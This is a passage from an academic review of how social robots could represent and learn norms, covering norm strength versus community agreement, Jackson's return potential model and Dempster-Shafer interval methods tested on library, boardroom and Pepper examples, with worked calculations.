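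Neither experiment includes a robot that is actually unsure about the norm. The polite question in the 2019 study is worded most like uncertainty, but Jackson and colleagues intended the student to hear it as indirect disapproval. Because people already use expressions of doubt to object mildly and politely, a robot that says "I am not sure this is allowed" and means it literally may sound mildly disapproving.

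Sincere questions also risk shifting people's views of what is permissible. Earlier studies that Jackson and colleagues cite found this effect when robots innocently asked for clarification. The two refusals that Jackson and colleagues tested had no such effect, and they suspect this is because neither implied that the robot was willing to comply. But "I am not sure this is allowed" does suggest that the robot would go ahead if it were allowed. Under norm B, the robot could reduce both risks by saying that it does not know whether machines may enter the room, but that any ban would be strict, so it will check with the librarian before it goes in.

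## Whether people separate strength from agreement

The calculations for the library robot assumed that a norm's strength is separate from the number of people who hold it. The evidence for this comes mainly from the words people use when they teach a norm, and from older surveys of what the members of an organization approve of. It counts against the idea that "frowned upon" and "forbidden" are loose synonyms. It also counts against the idea that a strong norm is simply one that more people endorse, in which case a robot could estimate agreement and do without strength.

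### Words for weak and strong norms

Malle (2020), in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, asked whether English speakers consistently rank words that express norms by strength. A parent correcting a child, or a local advising a visitor, signals how firmly the community expects compliance through their choice of word. If the words were synonyms, different listeners would have no reason to rank them alike.

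He measured consensus in two ways. The first is the average correlation between one person's answers and the group's, which is 1 when everyone answers alike and near 0 when the answers are unrelated. The second, an intraclass correlation, is a much stricter test that estimates how well one randomly chosen person's answers could replace another's.

For the first of four studies, Malle recruited 120 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and kept 94 after excluding empty and incomplete records. One group ranked 23 terms by how strongly they prohibit an action, and the other ranked 23 by how strongly they prescribe one. On average, people placed "frowned upon" below "unacceptable" and "unacceptable" below "forbidden". The correlation between a person's ranking and the group's averaged 0.76 for prohibitions and 0.60 for prescriptions, and the intraclass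 correlations were 0.59 and 0.37. Nine people's rankings correlated negatively with the group's, perhaps because some of them ranked the terms in reverse. Without those nine, the average correlations rise to 0.88 and 0.69. When people in other studies rated how good or bad various acts were, their correlation with the group averaged 0.72 for bad acts and 0.68 for good ones. People therefore agree about the order of these terms roughly as well as they agree about the morality of actual behaviour.

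A ranking forces people to put terms in order, even if they see no difference between them. In the second study, 393 people instead rated 10 to 13 terms each on a scale from 1 to 10. The average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the average ranks from the first study. Malle also divided the terms into two lists, with a few terms on both. The ratings of the shared terms differed by only 0.09 on average between the lists, so a term's apparent strength hardly depends on the terms around it.

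In the third study, 202 people imagined joining a new community and judged how strongly it wants its members to do, or not do, something that people there call "required" or "forbidden". Consensus was somewhat lower, with correlations of 0.68 for prohibitions and 0.57 for prescriptions. In the fourth, 190 people both ranked and rated eight terms, and the correlations were between 0.74 and 0.83. Malle then kept only the terms whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap in either task. Their mean ratings, on a scale from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely"), form five levels for prescriptions and five for prohibitions.

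| Prohibition | Mean strength | Prescription | Mean strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frowned upon | 4.25 | Suggested | 5.36 |
| Objectionable | 5.89 | Encouraged | 6.31 |
| Unacceptable | 7.31 | Called for | 7.31 |
| Barred | 9.47 | Expected | 8.87 |
| Forbidden | 10.58 | Required | 10.30 |

A community can therefore agree closely that one of its norms is weak. If every reader in a library says that talking is frowned upon, they agree as closely as readers in another library who all say it is forbidden.

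Raters agree more about the order of the words than about how strong each one is. The confidence interval for "objectionable" runs from 5.48 to 6.30, which with roughly 90 raters implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. Neighbouring terms are only one to two points apart, so a robot that hears one visitor call talking "objectionable" has only a rough idea of how strongly the visitor means it. Malle leaves open whether the steps between words are equal, for example whether "encouraged" exceeds "suggested" by as much as "called for" exceeds "encouraged". He also does not know whether the words keep their strength across subjects, for example whether an unacceptable harm is always worse than an objectionable one.

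### What the agreement figures count

Comparing strength with agreement requires a measure of agreement, and the agreement figures are harder to interpret than they look. Malle and colleagues reported rates from 94% to 21% in 2019 and labeled them "prevalence", but these rates count the people who thought to mention a rule, not the people who follow it.

A rule that comes to mind for only one person in three may still have almost everybody's support. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) showed 119 people pictures of public places such as a library, a beach and a boardroom, and gave them up to a minute per picture to type what they were supposed to do, allowed to do or not allowed to do there. Even the five most popular prescriptions and permissions came from only 30% to 75% of participants. The researchers then showed other people the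 same pictures with a list of actions and asked of each, for example, "Are you supposed to do this here?" For prescriptions that the first group had often typed, 95% of the answers were yes. The researchers had excluded 17 participants who gave very few yes answers to such items, which raises the figure a little, but far too little to explain the gap.

A yes-or-no question still doesn't separate agreement from strength. Participants also said yes to 51% of the prescriptions from other scenes, and Malle, Austerweil and their colleagues suggest that some of those rules apply, but more weakly. The 51% could equally mean that half of the participants thought the rules applied in full, or that everyone thought they applied weakly and half considered this enough for a yes.

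The network that Malle and colleagues proposed in 2019 for storing norms has a similar ambiguity, because it puts "strong or consensual" norms at its core and weaker or less consensual ones at the edge. A robot that stored only a norm's position in the network could not tell a strong norm from a widely accepted one.

### Whether demand follows from prevalence

Malle and colleagues (2019) accept a linear function of prevalence, severity and other factors as a first approximation of demand, but they hold that demand doesn't reduce to prevalence. They give two counterexamples, a declining norm that people still demand and an advantageous norm that hardly anyone needs to demand. These cases can also be used to test the approximation.

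Suppose that prevalence, severity and demand all run from 0 to 1 and that demand is the average of the other two. A library bans phone calls, the severity is 0.8, and 90% of readers comply, so the demand is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. Ten years later only 30% comply, but a phone call disturbs people as much as before. The formula now gives a demand of 0.55, while the staff and the older readers may insist on the ban as strongly as they used to. A formula based on present compliance can't produce this lag, though a designer could add past compliance as another factor.

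Suppose 95% of people keep to the right on the library's stairs for their own benefit, to avoid collisions. If the severity is 0.1, the formula gives a demand of about 0.53, even if readers would at most call the practice "suggested". Subtracting a term for private benefit corrects this case and keeps the function linear.

The formula has more trouble with plain habits. Malle and colleagues describe a hot day at the beach, when many people eat ice cream and many queue to buy it, but only the queueing is a norm. If 80% of visitors eat ice cream and nobody suffers when someone declines, the formula still gives a demand of 0.4 for eating it. Any function that adds a positive amount for prevalence will treat popular habits as weak norms unless another term cancels that amount. Multiplying prevalence by severity would give zero here, but the function would no longer be linear and would still miss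 the lag in the phone ban.

The approximation is therefore best used as a starting guess when a robot knows only how many people comply. In the same paper, Malle and colleagues list two better sources of evidence about demand, the intensity of people's exhortations and warnings and that of their sanctions. Both can be strong even when compliance is low.

People seem to make the same starting guess. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) ran six studies in which they told 2,671 participants that either 20% or 80% of people did a certain thing. The behaviours ranged from matters of fairness and harm to conventions and preferences. Participants who learned that a behaviour was common came to see it as more strongly expected and more moral than before, and those who learned that it was uncommon came to see it as less so.

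*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports a study by Jaeger that measured a related effect. Participants rated somebody's failure to take a precaution 4.98 points more negligent on a 21-point scale when they learned that 90% of people took it than when they learned that 10% did. The difference of 80 percentage points in prevalence thus moved the judgement by about a quarter of the scale. This is a weight of roughly 0.3 if prevalence and negligence both run from 0 to 1, so other factors could also have a large effect.

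Each of these experiments compared only two levels of prevalence, so they don't show that the relation is linear. They also measure what people infer about a norm, and a community may demand more or less than outsiders infer. The weight of prevalence may also vary. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) cites 2012 work by Aramovich and colleagues which suggests that strongly moralized attitudes may resist majority influence. If so, prevalence would have the least weight for the strongest norms.

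### Intensity and crystallization

Social psychologists measured strength of feeling and agreement separately long before anyone wanted to do so for robots. Jay Jackson's *A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles* (1963) describes a method called the return potential model. Jackson gave staff in four state mental hospitals short scenarios, such as a patient asking a psychiatrist for three days' leave with his wife. For each scenario, the staff rated six possible responses, each more authoritative than the last, on a nine-point scale from high approval to high disapproval. Plotting the average rating of each response gives a curve, and Jackson treats the whole curve as the norm.

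Intensity is the average distance of the curve from indifference, in either direction. Crystallization is the degree of agreement. Jackson measures it by adding up the variances of the ratings along the curve, so a low total means high crystallization. The table shows both measures for three imaginary reading rooms, where readers rate three acts from +4 (approve highly) to −4 (disapprove highly).

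| Reading room | Whispering | Talking | Shouting | Intensity | Sum of variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | All 0 | All −1 | All −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict | All 0 | All −4 | All −4 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Divided | Half +2, half −2 | Half +2, half −4 | Half 0, half −4 | 1 | 17 |

In the mild room the curve lies 0, 1 and 2 points from indifference, so the intensity is (0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1. In the divided room the average rating for talking is −1, and every reader's rating is 3 points from it, which gives a variance of 9. The variances for whispering and shouting are 4 each, so the total is 17.

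The mild and strict rooms both have perfect crystallization but differ greatly in intensity. The mild and divided rooms have identical average curves, so a robot that stored only the average would expect the same reaction to talking in both, even though talking would slightly annoy everyone in the mild room and outrage half the readers in the divided one. The proposed method of storing demand as a value with an interval around it would at least give the divided room a wide interval and the mild room a narrow one.

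Jackson's measure also understates how strongly a divided group feels, because he takes the intensity from the average curve, where strong feelings on opposite sides cancel out. In the example, the individual ratings in the divided room lie 2.33 points from indifference on average, more than twice the room's intensity.

Jackson notes that people can agree because they are all indifferent, and he expects the highest consensus about behaviour that everyone regards as a personal matter. Agreement alone is therefore no sign of a norm, so he looks for high crystallization together with high intensity. He also reports an indication that in some of the hospitals, staff cared less about authority where they agreed about it and felt strongly where they were in conflict. This is striking because disagreement ought to lower the intensity, as opposing views cancel out. The finding is tentative and covers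 a single topic, but it is a reason not to use consensus to estimate strength.

Some researchers nevertheless use the word "strength" for agreement. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* defines norm strength as the product of three factors: how much group members' expectations agree, how accurately those expectations predict what others do and believe, and how narrow the range of acceptable behaviour is. The mild and strict rooms would get the same score if their readers predicted one another equally well. In *Cultural influences on the effects of social norm appeals*, students read that either the majority of students or only a small number considered wasting food "definitely an unacceptable and despicable behaviour". The researchers call these messages strong and weak social approval, although both condemn waste equally harshly. A designer who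 copied strengths from such studies into a robot's norms would be storing how much people agree.

### Doubt about a single norm

None of this shows whether a person judging one norm keeps her own doubt about it separate from its strength. Malle's participants rated words, and his instructions asked them to infer from a speaker's phrase how strong the community's norm was. They had no reason to wonder whether the speaker was mistaken. The mean of 10.58 for "forbidden" suggests that they took the speaker's word almost at face value, as the task invited them to, since people who lowered their ratings for doubt would have ended well below the top of the scale.

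A direct test would vary the evidence for a rule independently of the rule's strength. Each of four groups would hear either one uncertain visitor or ten staff members say that talking is either frowned upon or forbidden. Participants would then say how sure they are that the rule exists and how much the community would mind a violation. If people separate the two, the number and standing of the speakers should mainly affect the first answer, and the choice between "frowned upon" and "forbidden" should mainly affect the second. The number of speakers could reasonably affect the second answer too, because ten people who bother to mention a rule probably care about it.

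Recent work comes close to this question. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* uses signals from natural moral discussions to examine how people respond to disagreement within a group and to the certainty its members express. This separates agreement from certainty, but the certainty is the group's, not the judge's own. A confident group might also convince a reader that a rule exists, that it is strict, or both.

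*Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026) builds the separation into a mathematical model. In the model, people's prior belief about how appropriate an act is has a mean, which is the expected appropriateness, and a variance, which is their uncertainty about it. Because the model assumes that people separate the two, it isn't evidence that they do. It also assigns a higher variance to situations whose standard is more controversial, more complex or less well defined, so one number again combines disagreement, doubt and vagueness.

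## A robot learns library rules as Dempster-Shafer intervals

A robot can also store two numbers with each norm. Sarathy and colleagues, who used the example of a newcomer in a library, gave every norm a Dempster-Shafer interval and wrote an algorithm that learns the interval from people's answers. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version and gives more detail about the experiments behind it. The width of the interval represents the robot's lack of evidence fairly well. The centre is harder to interpret, because it first stands for the robot's certainty and later for the share of people who agree.

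### Five library norms

In this format, a norm consists of a context, an action and a deontic operator (O for obligatory, F for forbidden or P for permitted). The operator has an interval [α, β], where α is the belief that the operator applies and β is the plausibility that it does. A norm with the interval [1, 1] is an ordinary logical statement that the robot treats as certain. Sarathy and colleagues give five examples for a library.

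| Norm | Interval | Width | Published reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being quiet is obligatory | [0.9, 1] | 0.10 | Strong support for a confident belief |
| Reading is permitted | [0.8, 0.95] | 0.15 | The same |
| Yelling is forbidden | [0.9, 1] | 0.10 | The same |
| Talking is obligatory | [0, 0.3] | 0.30 | Strong support for the belief that the operator does not apply |
| Talking is forbidden | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.30 | Little evidence either way |

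The readings in the last two rows don't match the numbers. Sarathy and colleagues call the interval for "talking is obligatory" narrow and the one for "talking is forbidden" wider, but both have a width of 0.3. The robot has a good deal of evidence about the ban, and that evidence conflicts. The belief in the ban is 0.3, the belief in its opposite is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and only 0.3 of the mass is uncommitted. The companion paper describes the same interval more accurately, as support for both truth and falsity. Sarathy and colleagues apparently took a centre near 0.5 as a sign of ignorance, although the format they chose can distinguish ignorance from conflict.

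Sarathy and colleagues claim that the format enables "the clean separation of norms from the evidence supporting them". The wording of the norm stays the same whatever the robot learns, and a sign, a frown or a spoken instruction can change the same interval. The companion paper adds that a designer could drop the operators and attach the interval to an ordinary statement, such as "talking is forbidden". The interval therefore concerns whether the statement is true. The format has no way to represent how strictly the library forbids talking, although Sarathy and colleagues say that norms may apply with unequal "deontic force" in different parts of the building.

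### How answers become an interval

The data came from two experiments on Mechanical Turk, which used the same picture tasks as the 2021 study by Malle, Austerweil and their colleagues. In the first, 100 people each typed either the permitted, the prescribed or the prohibited actions for four everyday scenes. For the library, 84% of the people who listed permissions typed reading, 68% studying and 47% sitting. Being quiet appeared in 32% of these lists, although libraries normally require it. People evidently count obligatory actions as allowed, so a high score for a permission doesn't mean that the action is optional.

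In the second experiment, 360 people judged 14 actions for each scene. Seven were the most frequent answers for that scene in the first experiment, and seven came from other scenes. People in the permission group answered yes or no to "Are you allowed to do this here?" or "Are you permitted to do this here?" For the library, 99% of the answers were yes for its seven most frequent actions, compared with 43% for the seven from other scenes, which included running, washing hands and talking.

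The algorithm treats each participant as a source whose endorsement of a norm is 1 for yes, 0 for no, or a third value for unknown. A designer can give some sources more weight, but here all of them counted equally. With 14 actions there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 strings of yes and no, and the robot treats each string as one hypothesis about what the library permits. It starts with all its mass on the full set of hypotheses, so every norm's interval starts at [0, 1].

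For each participant, the robot first calculates how far that person's answers alone support a norm N:

Bel(N | d) = Bel(N ∩ d) / [Bel(N ∩ d) + Pl(d \ N)]

Here d is the participant's string of answers, N ∩ d is the part where the norm holds, and d \ N is the part where it does not. If the participant said yes, d \ N is empty, so the second term is 0 and the result is 1. If the participant said no, N ∩ d is empty, so the result is 0. The formula for plausibility swaps Bel and Pl and gives the same two results. A yes therefore counts as [1, 1], a no as [0, 0], and an unknown as [0, 1].

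The robot then averages this with what it already believed:

new α = p1 × old α + p2 × α from the answer

It does the same for β. The designer chooses the weights p1 and p2, which add up to 1, to set how much the robot trusts earlier learning and the latest answer, respectively. Sarathy and colleagues use this average instead of Dempster's original rule for combining evidence, which has difficulties with conflicting sources. The table shows four answers about talking, with p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.1.

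| Answer | α | β | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | 0.100 | 1 | 0.900 |
| No | 0.090 | 0.900 | 0.810 |
| Unknown | 0.081 | 0.910 | 0.829 |
| Yes | 0.173 | 0.919 | 0.746 |

Each definite answer multiplies the width by 0.9, whichever way it goes. The unknown answer widens the interval a little.

Sarathy and colleagues would also let a robot infer endorsements from behaviour, so that a quiet patron counts as endorsing the rule to be quiet. This is weaker evidence, since the patron may have nobody to talk to. Malle and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that people who obey a prohibition usually leave nothing to observe. The published tests avoid the problem because the simulated robots learn from the participants' answers.

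### What the width records

In the main test, a simulated robot learns six permissions for the library and six for a boardroom. Participants had answered questions about ten of the twelve, and for a robot that always knows which room it is in, the intervals for those ten are 0.36 to 0.38 wide. All the participants said reading is allowed in the library and 42% said talking is, yet the learned intervals, [0.63, 1.0] for reading and [0.27, 0.64] for talking, are equally wide.

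The update rule explains this, because the interval's width depends only on the weights of the answers and the number of definite answers. The companion paper used 30 people's answers per context. If each new answer had a weight of one thirtieth, 30 definite answers would leave a width of 0.36.

The width therefore shows how much evidence the robot has, as Sarathy and colleagues say. They also write that the algorithm keeps uncertainty that reflects the imperfect agreement among the participants, but the widths don't reflect it, because disagreement moves the interval up or down the scale without widening it.

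Even so, an interval improves on a single probability. Nobody had answered questions about using computers in the boardroom, so the robot keeps [0, 1] for that norm, which represents having no evidence about it.

However, the width depends on the designer's choice of p2. With p2 = 0.1, the same 30 answers would leave a width of 0.04 instead of 0.36. The width also shrinks with each update, even if the update adds no new information. In some runs in the companion paper, the algorithm went through the same answers several times in random order. If the weights stay the same, five passes reduce a width of 0.36 to less than 0.01, although the robot has still heard from only 30 people. Constant weights also favour the most recent answers. At p2 = 0.1, the last 10 of 30 answers carry about two thirds of the answers' combined weight, so a very narrow interval may mostly reflect the views of the last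 few people the robot met.

### What the centre records

Sarathy and colleagues first define the centre of the interval as an estimate of "subjective certainty" that the operator applies, which reflects uncertainty about the norm. When they describe what the algorithm has learned, they treat the centre as the respondents' estimated endorsement, which reflects agreement. The companion paper similarly shifts from the "degree of truth" of the norm applying to the level of agreement among respondents.

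These meanings imply different results as the evidence grows. If the library either has a rule against talking or does not, a robot that hears from more people should become nearly certain one way or the other. The centre of the algorithm's interval instead approaches the share of people who say yes. After 300 answers with the same proportion of yeses, the interval would shrink almost to a point near 0.42 and stay near there however many more people the robot asked. Someone who read 0.42 as certainty would think the robot was still undecided, when it had a good estimate of how the community divides.

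When there are few answers, the centre of the interval isn't exactly the share of yes answers either. Let s be that share and w the width of the interval. If the answers carry roughly equal weight, then α = (1 − w) × s and β = α + w. For talking in the library, this gives 0.63 × 0.42 = 0.26 and 0.26 + 0.37 = 0.63, within 0.01 of the published interval. The published table lists ten shares for twelve norms, and this arithmetic confirms that 42% belongs to talking in the library. The uncommitted mass pulls the centre towards 0.5, so it is 0.455 rather than 0.42 for talking, and only about 0.81 for reading, which every participant allowed. A designer can recover the share by calculating α / (1 − w), which gives 0.43 for talking and 1 for reading.

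But even an exact share doesn't show what people meant by their answers. Two libraries with 100 patrons each could have different norms about talking. In one, 42 patrons think talking is fine and 58 think it is strictly forbidden. In the other, all 100 agree that it is mildly discouraged. When the robot asks the second group whether talking is allowed, some will say yes because nobody would stop a talker, and some will say no because people would prefer quiet. If 42 of them say yes, the robot learns the same interval for both libraries.

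The robot may still need to act differently in the two libraries. Suppose it has a message for a reader, and speaking aloud is worth 3 more than fetching a printed slip. The penalty is 10 for breaching a strict norm and 2 for breaching a mild one. In the divided library, the average penalty over the patrons is 0.58 × 10 = 5.8, so the robot should fetch the slip. In the library that mildly discourages talking, the penalty is 2, so it should speak. Asking more people the same question wouldn't help the robot tell the libraries apart, because each answer is a 1 or a 0. It would have to ask how much people mind, or which word from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" fits the rule.

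The 42% could have other causes too. Some participants may have pictured the checkout desk, and some may have thought that a murmur counts as talking. The experiment can't separate these explanations because participants could answer only yes or no.

### Two agents walk into a boardroom

Sarathy and colleagues designed the main test to study uncertainty about the context. Two simulated agents start in the library and move into a boardroom, learning from answers about each room. Agent 1 always knows which room it is in. Agent 2 is unsure only around the threshold, and it applies what it learns there to both rooms in varying degrees. The table shows some of the results.

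| Permission | Participants who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Drinking in the library | No answers | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

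Agent 1's intervals contain the participants' share for all ten norms that have data, and the formula above shows that they nearly always will. Agent 2's intervals miss it for six of the ten. Three of the misses are 0.03 or less, but for talking in the library, Agent 2's lower limit is 0.15 above the participants' share. That interval is 0.21 wide, compared with 0.37 for Agent 1. Agent 2 therefore seems to have more evidence, although its information about its surroundings is poorer, and it would conclude that most people allow talking in the library when most do not.

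The robot's uncertainty about which context applies has led to a confident error. Sarathy and colleagues expected an agent that is unsure of its context to be less certain about the norms, but they also expected its intervals to narrow because it would use the threshold answers twice. These effects oppose each other, and for norms with answers from both rooms, the net result was narrower intervals. They count this as a success because the algorithm reproduces how observers with different abilities come to hold different beliefs. That is fair for a model of learners, but a robot deciding whether to speak needs to account for the possibility that its interval describes another room.

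These numbers also give a rough estimate of how much boardroom data got mixed into the library rules. For Agent 2, α / (1 − w) for talking in the library is 0.57 / 0.79 = 0.72. Mixing the library's 42% with the boardroom's 100% gives 72% when about half of the weight comes from the boardroom. For drinking in the library, the same calculation gives 0.29 / 0.40, again about 0.72. Nobody had answered a question about drinking in the library, but 72% of participants allowed it in the boardroom.

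One repair is for the robot to widen the interval when it is unsure which room it is in. If it hears a yes when it thinks there is a 50% chance that it is in the library, it can count the answer as [0.5, 1] for the library, leaving half of the mass uncommitted. Starting from Agent 1's [0.27, 0.64], ten such answers with a weight of one thirtieth each lead to [0.34, 0.74], which is slightly wider and still contains 0.42. If the robot counts the same ten answers as certainly about the library, it reaches [0.48, 0.74], which is narrower and misses 0.42. Many more misplaced answers would eventually mislead the cautious robot too, but its interval would stay wide enough to give it a reason to ask.

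Sarathy and colleagues suggest instead that an agent could compare its interval with figures for human consensus, then correct its beliefs or improve its recognition of rooms. Agents could also compare intervals with each other and treat overlap as agreement. By that test, the two agents agree about talking in the library, since [0.27, 0.64] and [0.57, 0.78] overlap between 0.57 and 0.64.

### When the value means demand

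Malle and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Malle with the idea of showing prevalence as an interval around a norm's demand. Such an interval has a different meaning from one in the 2017 format. On the demand scale, where 0 is prohibited and 1 is prescribed, [0.27, 0.64] would describe a norm that leaves talking more or less optional. In the 2017 format, the same interval on "talking is permitted" means that about 42% of some 30 people said yes. A robot that took norms from both kinds of system would have to tell the two kinds of interval apart.

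Measuring demand on a single scale from prohibited to prescribed can also hide disagreement. Suppose half the nurses on a ward believe a robot must announce itself when it enters a room at night, to avoid startling the patient, and the other half believe it must not, to avoid waking him. Their answers are 1 and 0, and the average is 0.5, which the scale defines as permitted, although no nurse thinks the announcement is optional. A robot that stores 0.5 would do whichever was convenient and break a rule that half the staff hold firmly.

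The interval around the value may not reveal that the nurses are split. If it is a 95% confidence interval for the average, it runs from 0.40 to 0.60 after 100 nurses and from 0.47 to 0.53 after 1,000, so more data make the robot more confident in a verdict that no nurse holds. If it covers the spread of individual answers, it runs from 0 to 1, which in a Dempster-Shafer system would mean that the robot has no evidence.

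The 2017 format represents this ward better because it gives obligatory, forbidden and permitted separate intervals. The divided nurses would put both "obligatory" and "forbidden" near 0.5, whereas a ward that considers the announcement optional would put both near 0. Unlike the 2019 scheme, though, the 2017 format can't represent norm strength.

*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020), a later proposal, separates more of the quantities. It defines a norm by its community, context, action, deontic force and prevalence. Force runs from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest prescription, with permission at 0. Force and prevalence may each have their own Dempster-Shafer interval, so a robot can be sure that a norm is weak or unsure whether it is strong. The ward's answers would still average to 0, however. The paper also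 defines prevalence as the extent to which the community obeys the norm, but measures it by the share of people who say that the norm applies in a scene. The two can differ because people can recognize a rule that they often break.

Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, keep a norm's evaluation and its prevalence in separate slots and collect evidence for each. Their example is cheating, which is common but which few people would call permissible. Their evaluations are categories (obligatory, optional, impermissible), so evidence from the nurses would support "obligatory" and "impermissible" but not "optional". The categories have no degrees, so a mild prohibition and an absolute one get the same label.

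### Pepper asks three questions at a time

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) used the 2017 format on a real robot. They drove Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, through ten places on the Penn State campus: two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens. In each place, Pepper turned its head to film the room and guessed what kind of place it was, and then the experimenter gave it the correct label. Pepper was right in eight of the ten places. If a kind of place was new to Pepper, recognizing that it was new counted as being right.

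Pepper then asked up to three randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to talk loudly, talk quietly, be quiet, listen, watch or walk. The experimenter typed all the answers, taking them from the results of earlier norm studies, so Pepper learned one person's yes-or-no summary of what other people had said.

Pepper stored the first answer about an action as [1, 1] or [0, 0], which represents complete certainty. The 2017 algorithm, with a weight of one thirtieth, would have moved the interval only from [0, 1] to [0.03, 1] after one yes. Most of Pepper's norms have lost the interval's width, the most useful part of the format.

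Ayub and Wagner list 24 learned norms, of which 18 have the interval [0, 0] or [1, 1] and 6 have [0, 0.5] or [0.5, 1]. Pepper could ask at most six questions about each kind of place, which is consistent with the list only if the 18 norms rest on one answer each and the other 6 on two conflicting answers. So whenever Pepper repeated a question in a second place of the same kind, it received the opposite answer. (The count may be off by one, because the table has an entry for watching in a library, although according to the text Pepper never asked about it.) The experimenter may have varied the answers on purpose to demonstrate the update. Still, a single answer was a poor reason for certainty in this experiment.

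The update depends on the order of the answers. When the experimenter said no to quiet talking in the first library and yes in the second, Pepper's interval went from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. Its belief that quiet talking is permitted stayed at 0, although half of the answers supported it. The intervals of [0.5, 1] presumably come from a yes followed by a no, so the same two answers can produce an interval that leans against the permission or towards it. Averaging the answers with equal weights would give [0.5, 0.5] in either order.

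Some of the answers are also hard to interpret as permissions. One of the two answers about being quiet in an office was "no", which literally means that being quiet there breaks a rule. The experimenter may have answered as if Pepper had asked whether it *had* to be quiet.

The answers about quiet talking in the two libraries needn't conflict, since each may be correct for its own building. Pepper filed both under "library", so it became uncertain about the rule in each building. Ayub and Wagner left using these intervals to choose actions for future work. A robot that did use them in the second library would find [0, 0.5] for quiet talking and would probably keep silent, even though the experimenter had just told it that quiet talking was allowed there.

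## A newcomer learns a rule about shoes from what people say

Pepper learned from yes-or-no answers to its own questions. A newcomer to a community more often picks up rules from passing remarks, some vague and some made under pressure. Olson's doctoral dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), gives a method for learning from such remarks. Like the 2017 algorithm, the method uses Dempster-Shafer intervals, but it builds them differently.

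In Olson's example, someone visits Karli, a friend who has moved to a remote island. The island's people are called the Flarps. In the library, Karli whispers that you don't have to wear shoes in public. Later, in a coffee shop, a boss scolds the barista, Demarcus, who then yells at a customer to put on his shoes. The visitor wants to know what the Flarps think about wearing shoes in public.

### Turning a remark into evidence

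In this method, exactly one of three answers is correct, that wearing shoes is obligatory, optional or forbidden (Olson's word is "impermissible"). A less specific claim is a set of these answers. "Permissible" is {obligatory, optional}, and "omissible" (something a person may leave undone) is {optional, forbidden}.

Karli's remark rules out "obligatory" but doesn't distinguish between "optional" and "forbidden". Mass can go to any set of answers, so the visitor gives the mass from her remark to {optional, forbidden} and doesn't have to divide it between the two.

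The amount of mass depends on the speaker's reliability, which here means the chance that she is sincerely stating her own view. If Karli is sincere, she believes that shoes are not obligatory, and Olson treats a member's belief as a belief of the group. If she isn't sincere, her remark is no evidence about the Flarps. Olson assumes that people can speak freely in the library and gives Karli a reliability of 0.9. That puts 0.9 on {optional, forbidden} and leaves 0.1 on the full set of three answers. Demarcus spoke under pressure from his boss, so Olson gives his order a reliability of 0.3, which puts 0.3 on "obligatory" and leaves 0.7 on the full set.

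The figures 0.9 and 0.3 are illustrations. Olson proposes that listeners estimate such figures from their own behavior. The visitor asks himself how often he would state his real views in a library, or just after a scolding at work, and assumes that other people are like him. Olson admits that this leaves artificial agents with a "cold start" problem, since a robot has no record of its own honesty. The proposal also covers only insincerity, but Karli might sincerely believe that shoes are unnecessary because she moved to the island last month and nobody has corrected her yet.

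### Combining the two remarks

Olson combines the remarks using the statistician Arthur Dempster's rule. The rule treats the sources as independent, multiplies each mass from one by each mass from the other, and assigns the product to the answers the two share. In the table, "not obligatory" means the set {optional, forbidden}.

| | Karli: not obligatory (0.9) | Karli: uncommitted (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
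| Demarcus: obligatory (0.3) | No answer in common: 0.27 | Obligatory: 0.03 |
| Demarcus: uncommitted (0.7) | Not obligatory: 0.63 | Uncommitted: 0.07 |

The 0.27 measures the conflict between the speakers. Since the method assumes that the Flarps have a single view, Karli and Demarcus can't both be reliable about it. Dempster's rule therefore discards the 0.27 and divides the other masses by 0.73 so that they add up to 1. "Not obligatory" gets 0.863, "obligatory" gets 0.041, and 0.096 stays uncommitted. The interval for "not obligatory" is [0.863, 0.959].

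Taken separately, the answers "optional" and "forbidden" each have the interval [0, 0.959], because no remark supports either one on its own and little evidence counts against them. The visitor can therefore go barefoot with some confidence, but he doesn't know whether keeping his shoes on would offend anyone. He can see from the intervals that this is what to ask Karli, whose answer could settle it.

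### From an interval to a verdict

Olson argues that a person who has to act or predict needs a definite claim, so he converts each interval to true or false. A claim counts as true if the average of its belief and plausibility is at least 0.9. For "not obligatory" the average is (0.863 + 0.959) / 2 = 0.911, so the visitor concludes that the Flarps do not require shoes. Olson says he chose 0.9 arbitrarily, and a lower threshold would suit a gullible learner and a higher one a sceptical learner.

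The average reaches 0.9 exactly when belief in a claim exceeds belief in its opposite by 0.8, because plausibility is 1 minus the belief in the opposite claim. Here the difference is 0.863 − 0.041 = 0.822, which only just passes. If the visitor gives Karli a reliability of 0.85 instead of 0.9, the interval becomes [0.799, 0.940], the average falls to 0.869 and the claim counts as false. The verdict changes when Karli's reliability is about 0.887. It would also change if Karli's reliability stayed at 0.9 and Demarcus's rose from 0.3 to 0.36. Few people could say whether they would be honest in a library 90% or 85% of the time.

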